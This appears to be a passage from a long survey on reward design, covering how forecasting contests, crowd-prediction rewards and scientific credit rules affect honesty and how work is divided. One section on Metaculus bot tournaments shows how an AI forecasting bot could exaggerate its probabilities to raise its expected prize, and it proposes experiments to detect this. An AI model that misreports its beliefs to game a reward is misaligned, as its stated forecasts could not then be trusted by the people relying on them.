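Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2024) show in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that forecasters won't always be honest, even in a contest with many questions. Organisers often assume they will be, because luck matters less when there are more questions. In the paper's counterexample, one forecaster knows the true probability of every event, and its rivals know nothing and believe each probability is 0.5.

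Suppose each event has a 90 percent chance of going a particular way, and the rivals always report 0.5. If the informed forecaster honestly reports 0.9, it wins when more than 70 percent of the events go the likely way. If it reports 0.7, it wins when more than 60 percent do. Reporting 0.7 reduces its expected lead but makes it more likely to win, which Monroe and colleagues call hedging. They show that with 32 or more questions, reporting 0.7 is better than any strategy close to honesty, as long as the rivals are roughly honest.

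However, the informed forecaster has little to gain from hedging. In a contest with 32 questions, it would fail to win only about once in 1,200 times if it were honest, and less than once in 100,000 times if it hedged.

Weaker forecasters have a reason to exaggerate, since they need luck to win. Monroe and colleagues also find that two contestants are roughly honest when each thinks it could win and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes. This is more likely when the number of questions is moderate, because a long contest makes it clear who is better.

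### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that honesty cannot always be strictly the best strategy if the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner. Such a contest has finitely many possible results, but a forecaster can report infinitely many probabilities, so some dishonest reports must do just as well as the honest one.

Their solution is a lottery in which better forecasts earn a higher chance of winning. For one question and $n$ forecasters, it works as follows:

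1. The organiser gives each forecast a score between 0 and 1, using a proper scoring rule.
2. For each forecaster, the organiser subtracts the average score of its rivals from its own score.
3. The organiser divides this difference by $n$ and adds it to $1/n$ to get the forecaster's chance of winning.
4. The organiser draws the winner using these chances.

If forecaster $i$ scores $s_i$ and its rivals average $\bar{s}_{-i}$, its chance of winning is

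$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n}\left(s_i - \bar{s}_{-i}\right).$$

The differences add up to zero across the group, so the chances add up to 1. A forecaster can't change its rivals' scores, so it maximises its chance of winning by maximising its own expected score, which it does by reporting its true belief. If all five forecasters in the earlier example say 0.6, each has a 20 percent chance. If one says 1, its chance rises to 23.2 percent if the event happens but falls to 7.2 percent if it doesn't. On average, its chance falls to 16.8 percent.

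The drawback is that the best forecaster often loses. Even a perfect forecaster whose rivals are all completely wrong has only a $2/n$ chance of winning a single lottery, which is 40 percent with five forecasters and 2 percent with a hundred. When there are many questions, the organiser can hold a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most. The best forecaster's chance of winning the prize then approaches 1 as the number of independent questions grows. Honesty remains the best strategy if forecasters can't learn anything about one question from information about the others.

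According to Srinivasan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WOMAC*, the number of questions a contest like this needs to identify the best of $n$ forecasters grows like $n \log n$, compared with $\log n$ for an ordinary contest with honest forecasters. A related design needs only about $\log n$ questions, but it makes forecasters approximately rather than fully honest. Srinivasan and colleagues know of no meaningful competition that has used either design, and think one important reason is that both choose winners partly at random.

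One proposal is to score each forecaster against a combination of the other forecasters' predictions, weighted by how well those predictions fit the outcomes. This reduces the role of luck without using a lottery. On real forecasting data, this method identified who would do well on new questions better than the usual ranking did. But the same forecasts and outcomes always produce the same winner, so by Witkowski and colleagues' proof, the method can't guarantee that honesty is strictly best.

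### Sharing a pot without a contest

Lambert and colleagues' wagering scheme also compares a forecaster's score with the group's, but pays money instead of chances of winning. Suppose each of the five forecasters stakes $1. If all say 0.6, they get their stakes back. If one says 1 while the others say 0.6, it loses about 13 cents on average. A small lead earns only a small amount, so forecasters have no reason to take risks to come first. Better forecasters can expect to earn more without a lottery, but everyone has to risk their own money.

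In 2008, Lambert and colleagues suggested some variants that use the rivals' reports to choose the scoring rule. Witkowski and colleagues show that these variants can reward dishonesty when the rivals' reports contain useful information. They illustrate this with a forecaster whose payment is its score multiplied by a rival's stated probability. A well-informed rival tends to state a higher probability when the event is going to happen, so the forecaster's score carries more weight in those cases.

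Suppose an event has a prior probability of 50 percent, and the rival reports honestly, based on a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. A forecaster whose own signal leads it to believe the event has an 80 percent chance would do best to report about 85 percent. The lottery avoids this incentive to exaggerate because it subtracts the rivals' scores instead of multiplying by their reports.

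### Prizes for AI forecasters

Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs regular tournaments for bots, which are programs that forecast without human involvement. For the summer 2026 season, Metaculus (2026) announced a $50,000 prize pool and planned 300 to 500 questions. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* (2026), 173 bots took part in the spring season, including 62 that Metaculus ran itself.

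Sylvain's *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* explains the standard prize formula on Metaculus, a forecasting website. On each question, forecasters get a Peer score, which measures how much better or worse they did than the others. Metaculus adds up each forecaster's scores, and only forecasters with a positive total get a share of the prize pool, in proportion to the square of that total. With a $1,000 pool, three forecasters who have 1,200, 600 and 300 points would receive $762, $190 and $48.

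Prizes on an earlier Metaculus bot leaderboard follow this formula, with $9,658 for 4,020 points and $4,477 for 2,737 points. Under Metaculus's general competition rules, the standard formula applies unless a tournament's own page says otherwise. The summer 2026 announcement doesn't mention a different formula, so the standard one probably still applies to bots.

Sylvain advises forecasters to state their honest beliefs to maximise their total score. But the prize depends on the square of the total, and for a total $T$,

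$$E[T^2] = (E[T])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(T).$$

A forecaster can therefore increase its expected prize by taking risks that slightly lower its expected score. The lack of a penalty for a negative total makes such risks even more attractive.

How much a bot gains from this depends on its position. The Peer score is 100 times the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened, minus the other forecasters' average on the same measure. Suppose one question is left, a bot believes 0.8, and all the others have said 0.6. If the bot already has 1,200 points, its best report is about 0.81, which raises its expected prize by only about 0.01 percent. If it has 100 points, reporting 0.99 instead of 0.8 raises its expected prize by about a third. (Both figures treat the other bots' totals as fixed.)

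Sylvain's *New Tournament Scoring* explains that Metaculus considered prizes proportional to the total score, but found that they spread the money too thinly. Metaculus compared the alternatives on simplicity, how much went to the top forecasters, the penalty for joining late and the effect of adding easy questions, but did not list honesty as a criterion.

Developers could also try to profit from the formula by entering several bots that take different risks. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting Benchmark Series Spring 2026* (2026) prevents this by allowing each user only one bot that can win prizes.

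No published study seems to have tested whether bots exaggerate to win larger prizes. Metaculus' *FutureEval Forecasting Bot Maker Survey* asked 39 developers how they had built their bots for the autumn 2025 tournament. Its main finding was that the software built around the model makes a much larger difference when everyone uses leading models. The prize formula should not affect the forecasts of a bot that simply prompts a language model for a probability, unless the developer describes the formula in the prompt or adjusts the answers afterwards. Researchers could look for such adjustments by running the same bots on similar questions with and without a prize.

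## Crowd prediction under three reward rules

A reward rule can influence what forecasters choose to learn about, though models of forecasting contests usually take their information as given. Mann and Helbing (2017), in *Optimal incentives for collective intelligence*, compare three reward rules in a model where each agent studies one part of a problem and then votes. They find that splitting a fixed reward among correct agents produces better group predictions than paying each correct agent in full, but leaves most of a large problem unstudied. Paying only those who are right when the majority is wrong produces almost perfect predictions.

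### A vote on many factors

In the model, an outcome $Y$ is either +1 or −1. It could stand for whether a country's economy will grow faster than its trend next year. The outcome depends on $n$ independent factors, each equally likely to be +1 or −1:

$$Y = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \beta_i x_i\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the value of factor $i$ and $\beta_i$ is its importance, which is always positive. Each agent watches one factor and votes for the value it sees. If a share $\rho_i$ of the agents watches factor $i$, the majority vote is

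$$\hat{Y} = \operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} \rho_i x_i\right).$$

The vote is always right if the number of agents watching each factor is proportional to its importance, because the two sums then have the same sign.

Agents who earn less tend to copy those who earn more. The share watching factor $i$ therefore changes at the rate

$$\dot{\rho}_i = \rho_i\left(E(R_i) - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \rho_j E(R_j)\right),$$

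where $E(R_i)$ is the expected reward for watching factor $i$. A factor gains watchers if it pays more than average and loses them if it pays less.

A wrong vote earns nothing. A correct vote earns $f(z)$, where $z$ is the share of agents who voted the same way. Mann and Helbing compare three versions of $f$:

- Binary rewards: $f(z) = 1$. This is full payment.
- Market rewards: $f(z) = 1/z$. This is a split reward.
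- Minority rewards: $f(z) = 1$ if $z$ is below one half, and 0 otherwise.

Because there are only two possible answers, minority rewards pay out only when the group is wrong.

Mann and Helbing ran simulations with 3 to 10,000 factors, drawing each factor's importance from a uniform distribution. With fewer than ten factors, the majority vote was right more than 90 percent of the time under all three rules. The differences between the rules grew with the number of factors. In the table, entropy measures diversity, and $k$ bits correspond to an even spread of agents over $2^k$ factors. The entropies and the accuracy for binary rewards are approximations based on where the agents ended up.

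| 10,000 factors | Factors watched | Entropy | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary rewards | Almost only the most important | About 0 bits | About 51% |
| Market rewards | The most important 10% | About 10 bits | About 65% |
| Minority rewards | All, in proportion to importance | About 13 bits | Close to 100% |
| Equal numbers on every factor | All | 13.3 bits | About 80% |

Market rewards did worse than spreading the agents evenly, except in the smallest problems. Agents reached the same distribution whether they began evenly spread or with half of them on the most important factor.

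### Why the split reward leaves factors unwatched

This seems to conflict with the simple theory of split rewards, in which agents spread out until the share of agents choosing each answer matches its probability. In that theory, an agent who leaves a crowded answer shares any reward with fewer agents. In Mann and Helbing's model, an agent who leaves a crowded factor still has only two answers to choose from, and about half of the other agents will give the same one.

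An agent watching factor $i$ always agrees with the others who watch it, and agrees with everyone else about half the time. The average share of agents who vote the same way is therefore $(1+\rho_i)/2$. If $p_i$ is the chance that factor $i$ matches the outcome, the expected market reward is roughly

$$\frac{2p_i}{1+\rho_i}.$$

(This leaves out random variation in the vote, which affects all factors almost equally when there are many.)

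Crowding matters only through $\rho_i$, which is tiny when there are thousands of factors. With 10,000 factors, the most important one matches the outcome about 50.7 percent of the time, and the least important about 50 percent. An agent watching the most important factor is right about 1.4 percent more often than one watching the least important. Sharing the reward would cancel this advantage only if 1.4 percent of all agents watched that factor, which is 140 times an equal share.

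There are far too few agents for the top factors to become that crowded. By this approximation, the agents all end up on the most important 12 percent of factors, close to the 10 percent in the simulations. The top 10 percent of factors account for only about 19 percent of the total importance, so the vote leaves out most of what determines the outcome.

The split reward still produces high coverage, as the simple theory predicts. With two possible answers, at least one agent is right whenever the agents disagree, so coverage is nearly perfect even if no agent watches most of the factors. But a correct majority vote requires more than one correct agent, and the split reward does little to increase the number of correct agents beyond one.

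Mann and Helbing suggest that stock markets and prediction markets also neglect large numbers of weak factors. The model is limited evidence for this because each agent has one vote and cannot see how the others are voting, while traders can see prices and invest more when they think a price is badly wrong.

### Smaller problems

Market rewards looked better in Hong, Page and Riolo (2012), *Incentives, Information, and Emergent Collective Accuracy*, the source of Mann and Helbing's first two reward rules. They simulated 101 agents that paid a small cost for each factor they studied and learned from experience what to predict. With five equally important factors, an agent studying one factor would be right 68.75 percent of the time. The majority was right 96.4 percent of the time under market rewards and 87.4 percent under full payment. If agents could also copy each other's methods, the majority's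 figures fell to 95.4 and 84.8 percent.

These results are consistent with Mann and Helbing's. When all factors are equally informative, no factor has an advantage that could make up for a smaller share of the reward, so even a weak penalty for crowding keeps the agents spread out. Under full payment, they drift at random and sometimes neglect a factor. Hong and colleagues also found that market rewards were not always enough, with accuracy of around 90 percent when there were nine factors of random importance.

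In one example, four factors determine the outcome, and the first outweighs any two of the others but not all three together. The first factor matches the outcome seven times in eight, and each of the others five times in eight. Under full payment, everyone watches the first factor and the vote is right 87.5 percent of the time. If 40 percent watched the first and 20 percent watched each of the others, the vote would always be right.

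Suppose a share $p$ of the agents watches each of the three minor factors. Under market rewards, watching the first factor pays

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1+\frac{3}{1-p}+\frac{3}{1-2p}\right),$$

and watching one of the minor factors pays

$$\frac{1}{8}\left(1+\frac{2}{1-p}+\frac{1}{1-2p}+\frac{1}{3p}\right).$$

The last term covers the case where the three minor factors together outweigh the first. The reward is then large because few agents are right, but this happens only one time in eight. The two payments are equal when $p$ is about 0.094, which leaves 72 percent of the agents on the first factor. The majority vote therefore still follows the first factor every time and is no more accurate than under full payment.

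Hong and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for crowding, a reward proportional to one over the square of the number of correct agents, and found that it did only slightly better. In Mann and Helbing's model, squaring would roughly double the effect of $\rho_i$. By the approximation above, agents would then watch about 17 percent of the 10,000 factors instead of 12, and accuracy would rise from about 67 to 70 percent.

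### Paying those who could have corrected the group

Minority rewards solve the four-factor example. With 72 percent of the agents watching the first factor, the group is wrong whenever the other three factors all disagree with the first. Agents watching those three earn the reward one time in eight, while agents watching the first factor never earn it. Agents therefore leave the first factor until fewer than half are watching it. The vote is then always right, so the rewards stop and no agent has a reason to switch factors.

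The same process works in large problems. Suppose the agents are spread in proportion to importance, except that slightly too many watch factor A and slightly too few watch factor B. The group then sometimes makes a mistake when the two factors disagree and the vote is close. Mann and Helbing show that in these cases agents watching A earn nothing, agents watching B always earn the reward, and the rest earn it about half the time. Agents therefore move from A to B until the mistakes stop. Their proof covers only certain small disturbances, but the simulations also settled close to the ideal distribution.

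The cutoff at one half matters because it makes the reward depend on whether the group was wrong. Accuracy fell when Mann and Helbing instead rewarded correct agents who made up less than 40 or 60 percent of the group. One drawback is that the reward becomes rarer as the group improves. The model assumes that agents reliably receive their expected reward, but real agents might need many rounds to notice a difference between factors if the group is wrong only once in a hundred.

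A 2025 paper by Guocheng Wang, Joshua Plotkin and colleagues, *Individual incentives that promote collective intelligence*, introduced a similar reward called feedback. Wang, Su and Plotkin (2026), in *An evolutionary origin of collective decision making in humans and machines*, apply it to yes-or-no votes. An agent with opinion $Y_A$ receives

$$Y_A(Y-\hat{Y}).$$

The feedback reward is zero when the group is right. When the group is wrong, agents on the correct side gain and the others lose, and the amounts are larger for stronger opinions. Full payment rewards experts on the most informative factor, while a split reward pays somewhat more to niche experts, who are right when fewer others are. The feedback reward favours reformers, whose opinions would have moved the group towards the truth.

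If every opinion has strength one, feedback equals four times the minority reward minus an amount that is the same for everyone in that round, so the two rules push agents in the same direction. Wang and colleagues prove that, in a large and varied population, feedback reduces the group's error, weighted by the margin of the vote, until all strategies earn the same. In simulations with 10, 50 and 100 factors, accuracy became nearly perfect.

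This only works if the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the factors. If the outcome is instead positive when two factors have the same sign and negative when their signs differ, neither factor is informative alone, and a single majority vote cannot solve the problem under any reward rule. Wang and colleagues solve it by dividing the agents into groups that each vote, then taking the majority of the groups' votes.

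Feedback alone still does no better than chance in this two-stage vote, because it also rewards agents who could not have changed their group's clear majority. Wang and colleagues therefore limit feedback to agents whose group's verdict would change if they withdrew their opinion or if a second agent repeated it. Like a marginal-contribution reward, this accounts for the difference an agent can make. With 101 groups, the limited feedback was 92 to 97 percent accurate on four two-factor problems. On a harder problem with six factors, the best accuracy was 57 percent with two stages of voting, 87 percent with three and 90 percent with four.

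### Agents who misreport

Mann and Helbing's agents always vote for the value they observe. If agents could choose how to vote, minority rewards could make it profitable to vote for the opposite value. In the four-factor example, suppose 72 percent of the agents watch the first factor. One of them would earn nothing by voting honestly. If it voted for the opposite of what it sees, it would earn the reward one time in eight and be wrong the other seven times.

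Under minority rewards, reversed votes can make the majority more accurate, because each one cancels an honest vote on the same factor and so reduces the weight of a factor that had too much. If between 22 and 31 percent of all agents watch the first factor and reverse their votes, the majority is always right. The rewards then stop, so honest and dishonest votes earn the same.

Wang and colleagues' simulations support this. Their agents begin with random beliefs about whether a factor is evidence for or against the outcome, yet feedback leads to nearly perfect predictions when the outcome depends on a weighted sum of the factors. But these agents change strategy gradually, by copying others. If everyone watching the first factor in the four-factor example instead reversed their vote at once, accuracy would fall from 87.5 to 12.5 percent.

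Misreporting does more harm when agents can predict the majority vote. Suppose a poll shows that 70 percent of a large group will vote for A, and an agent believes A is correct with probability 0.9.

| Expected reward | Vote for A | Vote for B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| Market | 1.29 | 0.33 |
| Minority | 0 | 0.10 |

Under minority rewards, a vote for A cannot earn anything, even if A is correct, so the agent should vote for B whatever it has observed. Under market rewards, it should vote for A if it thinks A's probability is higher than A's share of the vote. If many agents respond to the poll under minority rewards, they are trying to predict each other's votes instead of the outcome, as in the minority game. Keeping votes secret until the end would help, but wouldn't prevent the problem on questions where most people's opinions are already well known.

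### When agents can see earlier votes

If agents vote one after another, full payment gives them a reason to copy earlier votes. *Optimising collective accuracy among rational individuals in sequential decision-making with competition* (Mann, 2023) models 25 agents who each have a private signal that points to the correct answer two times in three. If they all voted on their own signals, the majority would be right about 96 percent of the time. Under full payment, they also learn from earlier votes, which makes the average agent more accurate but the majority less accurate, because early mistakes can spread.

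Mann derives a reward that removes the incentive to copy. In this example, each earlier vote for an answer halves the reward for choosing it. Suppose two agents have voted for A, and the third has a private signal that favours B by two to one. The earlier votes together favour A by four to one, so the third agent still thinks A has a two-thirds chance of being correct. But the reward for A is only a quarter of the reward for B, so the agent votes for B. It thinks B is probably wrong, but its vote adds its signal to the tally.

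A reward that each agent shared only with earlier voters for the same answer would not always offset the evidence from those earlier votes. If ten agents had voted for A on their own signals and none for B, the evidence would favour A by 1,024 to 1, but the reward for a correct vote would be only 11 times as large for B as for A. Mann finds that the halving rule doesn't need to be exact, and that a wide range of penalties makes the majority more accurate.

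People seem to copy more when paid for their own accuracy. In a 2019 experiment reported in *Self-serving incentives impair collective decisions by increasing conformity*, Bazazi, von Zimmermann and colleagues asked 141 people in 23 groups to mark places on a map of London. Everyone answered twice, and in some rounds they saw the group's average first answer before giving their second. People earned entries in a prize draw for the accuracy of either their own answer or the group's average.

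When people earned entries for their own answers, seeing the average made their final answers less diverse and increased the group's error. Bazazi and colleagues put the probability of each effect above 99 percent. They found little evidence of either effect when people earned entries for the group's answer. These results don't show how large the difference between the two payment rules is, and there was no strong evidence that either rule produced lower errors overall. Deffner, Mezey and colleagues (2024) also found that group rewards made people rely less on what others were doing (*Collective incentives reduce over-exploitation of social information in unconstrained human groups*).

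Bazazi and colleagues criticise Mann and Helbing's proposal because people must know what others think before they can tell whether their own opinion is in the minority. However, their experiment did not test that proposal. The individual reward in the experiment was a form of full payment, since one person's accurate answer did not reduce what another could earn.

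## Scientific credit and the choice of research problems

A research community often needs just one member to solve a problem, whereas a majority vote is right only if more than half of the voters are right. The community therefore gains when researchers try different problems and methods. Researchers mostly choose for themselves what to work on, and many want credit such as prizes, citations or promotion.

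Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, asks whether researchers who want credit might spread across approaches better than researchers who each back the most promising one. Michael Strevens took up the question in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), which explains the priority rule as a way of allocating resources among research programmes. Under this rule, the first person to make a discovery gets all the credit, however close others were.

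The priority rule works much like a split reward. If four equally good researchers start on a problem at the same time and one of them solves it, each had a one in four chance of being first, so each one's expected share of the credit was a quarter.

Unlike a forecaster, a researcher can respond to a split reward without misreporting anything. A chemist may think that one theory is probably true and openly work on its rival. Kitcher doubts that being free to do this is enough to make researchers spread out, because someone who only wants to hold true beliefs still has reason to work on the better-supported theory. But a community can benefit when some researchers work on the less-supported one. In the 1920s and 1930s, a few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift even though geophysical arguments seemed to rule it out.

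### Two communities of chemists

In Kitcher's main example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can either study X-ray photographs or guess and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so all the chemists in one country use them. If only model-building can reveal the structure, they never find it.

In a neighbouring country, the chemists care only about a prize for the discoverer. If a method works, everyone using it is equally likely to win, so a chemist's chance of the prize is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it. Let $p_1(n)$ be the chance that X-rays succeed with $n$ chemists, and $p_2(N-n)$ the chance that models succeed with the other $N-n$. A chemist gains by switching from X-rays to models when

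$$\frac{p_2(N-n+1)}{N-n+1} > \frac{p_1(n)}{n}.$$

This is the usual condition for moving under a split reward, except that a method's chance of success grows with the number of people who use it. In one version, Kitcher uses $p_i(n) = p_i(1-e^{-kn})$, where $p_i$ is the chance of success with unlimited people and $k$ determines how quickly the chance approaches $p_i$ as people are added.

Suppose there are 100 chemists, $p_1$ is 0.6, $p_2$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 0.1. (Kitcher assumes that the two methods can't both work, so their chances add up.)

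| | Chemists on X-rays | Chemists on models | Chance of finding the structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone backs the better method | 100 | 0 | 60.0% |
| Everyone wants the prize | 68 | 32 | 88.7% |
| Best possible division | 53 | 47 | 89.4% |

The first chemist to leave X-rays raises their own chance of the prize from 0.6 to 2.9 percent, and others follow until switching no longer improves their chances. Too few switch to maximize the community's chance of finding the structure, because each chemist compares the average chance per person on the two methods rather than how much one more person would add to each. The 68th chemist on X-rays adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the community's chance, while a 33rd model-builder would add 0.12 points.

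The prize can also fail completely. Kitcher's other version has a method make little progress until it has a critical mass of people:

$$p_i(n) = p_i\,\frac{3n^2 - 2n^3/(kN)}{k^2N^2} \quad\text{for } n<kN,$$

and $p_i(n) = p_i$ once $kN$ people use it. If $k$ is 0.2, each method needs 20 of the 100 chemists to reach its full potential. A lone model-builder would then have a 0.2 percent chance of the prize, compared with 0.6 percent for each chemist on X-rays. Nobody leaves, and the community does no better than one in which everybody backs the favourite. Because the critical mass in this formula grows with the community, large communities are more likely to get stuck.

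Kitcher's remedy is for several people to switch together, for example when the head of a laboratory decides what its members work on. If a laboratory of ten switched to building models, each member's chance would rise to 1.5 percent. Other chemists would then have reason to join them, until about a third of the community was building models and both methods had reached their full potential.

### The price of anarchy

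A research community usually has many problems of differing importance, and several people may solve the same one. Kleinberg and Oren (2011), in *Mechanisms for (mis)allocating scientific credit*, study credit in such a community. Carmon, Fosli and Gruver (2018), in *Incentives in Choosing Academic Research Projects*, restate the basic model. Each researcher chooses one project. Project $j$ has importance $w_j$, and researcher $i$ would succeed at it with probability $p_{i,j}$, independently of the others. Those who succeed share credit of $w_j$ equally. If $X_j$ is the set of researchers on project $j$, expected coverage is

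$$W = \sum_j w_j\left(1-\prod_{i\in X_j}(1-p_{i,j})\right).$$

A second researcher on a project isn't necessarily wasted, because the first may fail. If two people each independently have a 50 percent chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one solves it is 75 percent.

The price of anarchy measures how much a group can lose when its members choose for themselves. It is the best possible coverage divided by the coverage at the worst equilibrium. Kleinberg and Oren showed that it is at most 2 in this model, using the same theorem by Adrian Vetta that gives the bound for the treasure hunt.

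The proof uses three properties of the split reward. First, the researchers' expected credits add up to coverage. Second, each researcher's expected credit is at least as much as they add to coverage, since a sole discoverer gets everything and a co-discoverer gets a share despite adding nothing. Third, an extra researcher adds less to a project when more people are already working on it.

Now compare an equilibrium with the best assignment. No researcher can gain by moving alone to the project that the best assignment would give them. Each one's current credit is therefore at least as large as what they would add to coverage there. Summed over all researchers, the current credits equal the equilibrium coverage, $W_{eq}$. The possible additions sum to at least the gap between the best coverage and the present one, $W_{best}-W_{eq}$, because each person would add at least as much alone as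 after everyone else had also moved. So

$$W_{eq} \ge W_{best}-W_{eq},$$

and the best coverage can't be more than twice the equilibrium coverage.

If $n$ researchers are equally good at each project, the exact worst-case ratio is $2-1/n$. The earlier treasure-hunt example reaches this limit, since its ten agents crowded onto one answer and covered 0.5 instead of 0.95, a ratio of 1.9.

The bound depends on co-discoverers dividing the credit, and Carmon and colleagues doubt that they always do. When two groups publish almost the same result at almost the same time, other papers tend to cite both, and neither group loses half its credit. Suppose every co-discoverer gets 90 percent of the full credit, however many there are. Ten researchers, each sure to succeed, choose among one project worth 1.12 and nine worth 1. If they all choose the first project, each receives 1.008, which is more than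 the 1 they could earn alone elsewhere. Coverage is then 1.12, instead of the 10.12 they would reach by each choosing a different project. A 10 percent penalty may look realistic for two groups, but here it doesn't keep all ten researchers from choosing the same project.

Carmon and colleagues also model researchers' dislike of being scooped by subtracting a fraction of a project's importance from a researcher's payoff whenever somebody else succeeds at it. For equally able researchers who don't randomise, a suitable penalty lowers the price of anarchy from 2 to below 1.5. In simulations with 50 such researchers and 100 projects, the penalty improved average performance by over 10 percent and brought coverage close to the maximum. The dislike of being scooped may therefore make the research community more productive.

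Aversion to failure can instead lead to extremely low coverage. Carmon and colleagues show that this can happen when researchers accept only projects with a good chance of success, or when they give up expected credit for a more predictable amount.

### Giving too much credit

Scientists often complain that some questions attract more credit than they deserve, and that famous researchers get too much of the credit for shared discoveries. The sociologist Robert Merton called famous researchers' advantage the Matthew effect. Kleinberg and Oren show that both distortions can raise a community's total output.

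Suppose two researchers choose between a project worth 1 and a project worth 0.5, and each is sure to succeed at either. If both choose the first, they split the credit and get 0.5 each, and neither can gain by moving to the second. Coverage is then 1, although they could have covered 1.5 by choosing different projects. If a foundation raises the credit for the second project to 0.6, one of them has reason to move.

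Giving a famous researcher extra credit can also lead the two researchers to choose different projects. Suppose one is so well known that they would get 80 percent of any shared credit. That researcher always prefers the first project, which gives them at least 0.8. The other would get only 0.2 there, and so chooses the second project for 0.5. The unequal split raises coverage to 1.5 and determines who takes which project, so neither researcher has to guess whether the other will switch.

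Both methods require a lot of information. Collet and Korman point out that a funder who sets the credit for each project has to know how many researchers there are. With two researchers, a funder could offer equal credit for the two best projects and none for the rest. A third researcher would then join one of those projects, leaving the third-best uncovered. Giving different rewards for the same work also requires someone to decide who gets more, and researchers may find the result unfair.

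Even a funder who knew everything might struggle to calculate the right credits. *Re-incentivizing Discovery* (2016) cites a related game in which each agent picks one task and agents differ in ability. Some rewards lead to the best result, but finding them is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large case.

### The exclusive reward

Collet and Korman leave the value of each project alone and change what happens when several people choose the same one. In their dispersal game, site $x$ has value $f(x)$, and one visitor is enough to collect all of it for the group. If each of the $k$ agents chooses site $x$ with probability $p(x)$, expected coverage is

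$$\operatorname{Cover}(p)=\sum_x f(x)\left(1-(1-p(x))^k\right).$$

The term $(1-p(x))^k$ is the chance that nobody visits site $x$. An agent who visits $x$ with $\ell-1$ others receives $f(x)\,C(\ell)$, where $C(1)=1$ and $C(\ell)$ never increases with $\ell$. The split reward has $C(\ell)=1/\ell$, and the exclusive reward has $C(\ell)=0$ for $\ell \geq 2$. A negative $C(\ell)$ penalizes agents for visiting the same site.

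The table shows the symmetric equilibrium for two agents and sites worth 1 and 0.5.

| What each agent gets if they meet | Chance of choosing the first site | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| The site's full value | 1 | 1.00 |
| Half its value (split reward) | 1 | 1.00 |
| A quarter of its value | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| Nothing (exclusive reward) | 0.67 | 1.17 |
| A fine of half its value | 0.56 | 1.15 |

Under the exclusive reward, an agent gets 1 for visiting the first site or 0.5 for visiting the second, but only if the other agent visits the other site. If each agent chooses the first site with probability $q$, the expected rewards are $1-q$ for the first site and $0.5q$ for the second, which are equal at $q=2/3$. The first site then goes unvisited with probability 1/9 and the second with probability 4/9, so expected coverage is 8/9 plus half of 5/9, or about 1.17. If the agents were assigned to different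 sites, coverage would be 1.50.

The exclusive reward achieves the highest coverage of any shared strategy, as Collet and Korman prove, because it pays agents for exactly what the group needs. An agent who visits $x$ is paid only if the other $k-1$ agents stay away, so it expects

$$f(x)(1-p(x))^{k-1}.$$

If all the agents become slightly more likely to visit $x$, coverage rises at $k$ times this rate. At the symmetric equilibrium, every site that agents visit has the same expected payment and no other site has a higher one, so shifting a little probability from one site to another can't raise coverage. Larger shifts can't either, because each site has diminishing returns. Fines are harmful because they make agents avoid good sites even when another visit would add more coverage there than elsewhere.

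No other rule of this form is best for every set of values. To prove this, Collet and Korman take many sites whose values differ only slightly, so that agents who maximise coverage visit at least $2k$ of them. These agents would be in equilibrium under another rule only if every visited site gave the same expected reward. But the expected reward is then a nonconstant polynomial in $f(x)^{1/(k-1)}$ of degree at most $k-1$, which can take the same value at no more than $k-1$ points, so it can't be equal at all the visited sites.

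In the two-site example, a funder could get the same coverage with a split reward as with the exclusive reward by raising the credit for the second site from 0.5 to 0.8 if there are two agents, or to about 0.93 if there are ten. A funder can set the exclusive reward without knowing the number of agents, but the agents still need to know it, because at the symmetric equilibrium each chooses the first site with probability 0.67 if there are two agents and about 0.52 if there are ten.

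The main weakness of the exclusive reward is that agents earn very little. In the two-site example, each agent expects 0.33 under the exclusive reward and 0.50 under the split. With ten agents and the same two sites, each expects about 0.001 and 0.15 respectively, while switching from the split to the exclusive reward raises coverage only from 1.491 to 1.499. Collet and Korman's agents have to visit some site, but real researchers could leave for another field. A funder with many researchers and few problems would therefore pay almost nobody and gain only a tiny improvement in coverage. The exclusive reward is more useful when good problems are plentiful and two people rarely choose the same one.

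It also gives researchers a reason to spoil each other's results. A researcher who has found nothing could announce a rival's discovery as their own, and neither would be paid. Under a split reward, the rival would keep half. But an agent's owner gains nothing by sending a clone to the same problem, since the two would cancel each other's reward. Security contests also have to decide how to treat such duplicates.

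### Hidden successes

In the dispersal game everyone chooses once, but research takes time, and researchers learn from each other's failures. In *Contests for Experimentation*, Halac, Kartik and Liu (2016) study a prize for an innovation that may be impossible. The sponsor needs only one success. To make it as likely as possible, the sponsor chooses how to divide the prize and whether to announce successes as they happen.

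Halac and colleagues find that sharing the prize and hiding successes can together keep contestants working for longer than an openly reported winner-takes-all race. Neither change helps by itself, because sharing reduces what a success is worth and hiding successes makes contestants worry that somebody has already won.

Suppose two researchers compete for $100,000 over two periods, and each period of work costs a researcher $6,000. The innovation is possible with probability 1/3. If it is possible, a researcher who works has a 1/2 chance of success in each period. Both work in the first period. The table shows how much a researcher who failed in the first period can expect to win by trying again, assuming the other researcher also tries again unless they have already succeeded. For open contests, the table shows the case where both failed in the first period.

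| | Successes announced | Successes hidden |
|---|---|---|
| First success takes the prize | $4,167 | $3,750 |
| All who succeed share equally | $4,167 | $6,250 |

Only the hidden contest with equal sharing makes it worth spending another $6,000. In the open contests, a researcher who sees that both have failed puts the probability that the innovation is possible at 1/9. A success would be worth $75,000 on average, since there is an even chance that the other researcher succeeds in the same period and takes half. With a 1/2 chance of success if the innovation is possible, the expected reward is $75,000 × 1/9 × 1/2 = $4,167. Even for a researcher who expected the other to quit, it would be only $5,556, still below the $6,000 cost, so both give up in the winner-takes-all race.

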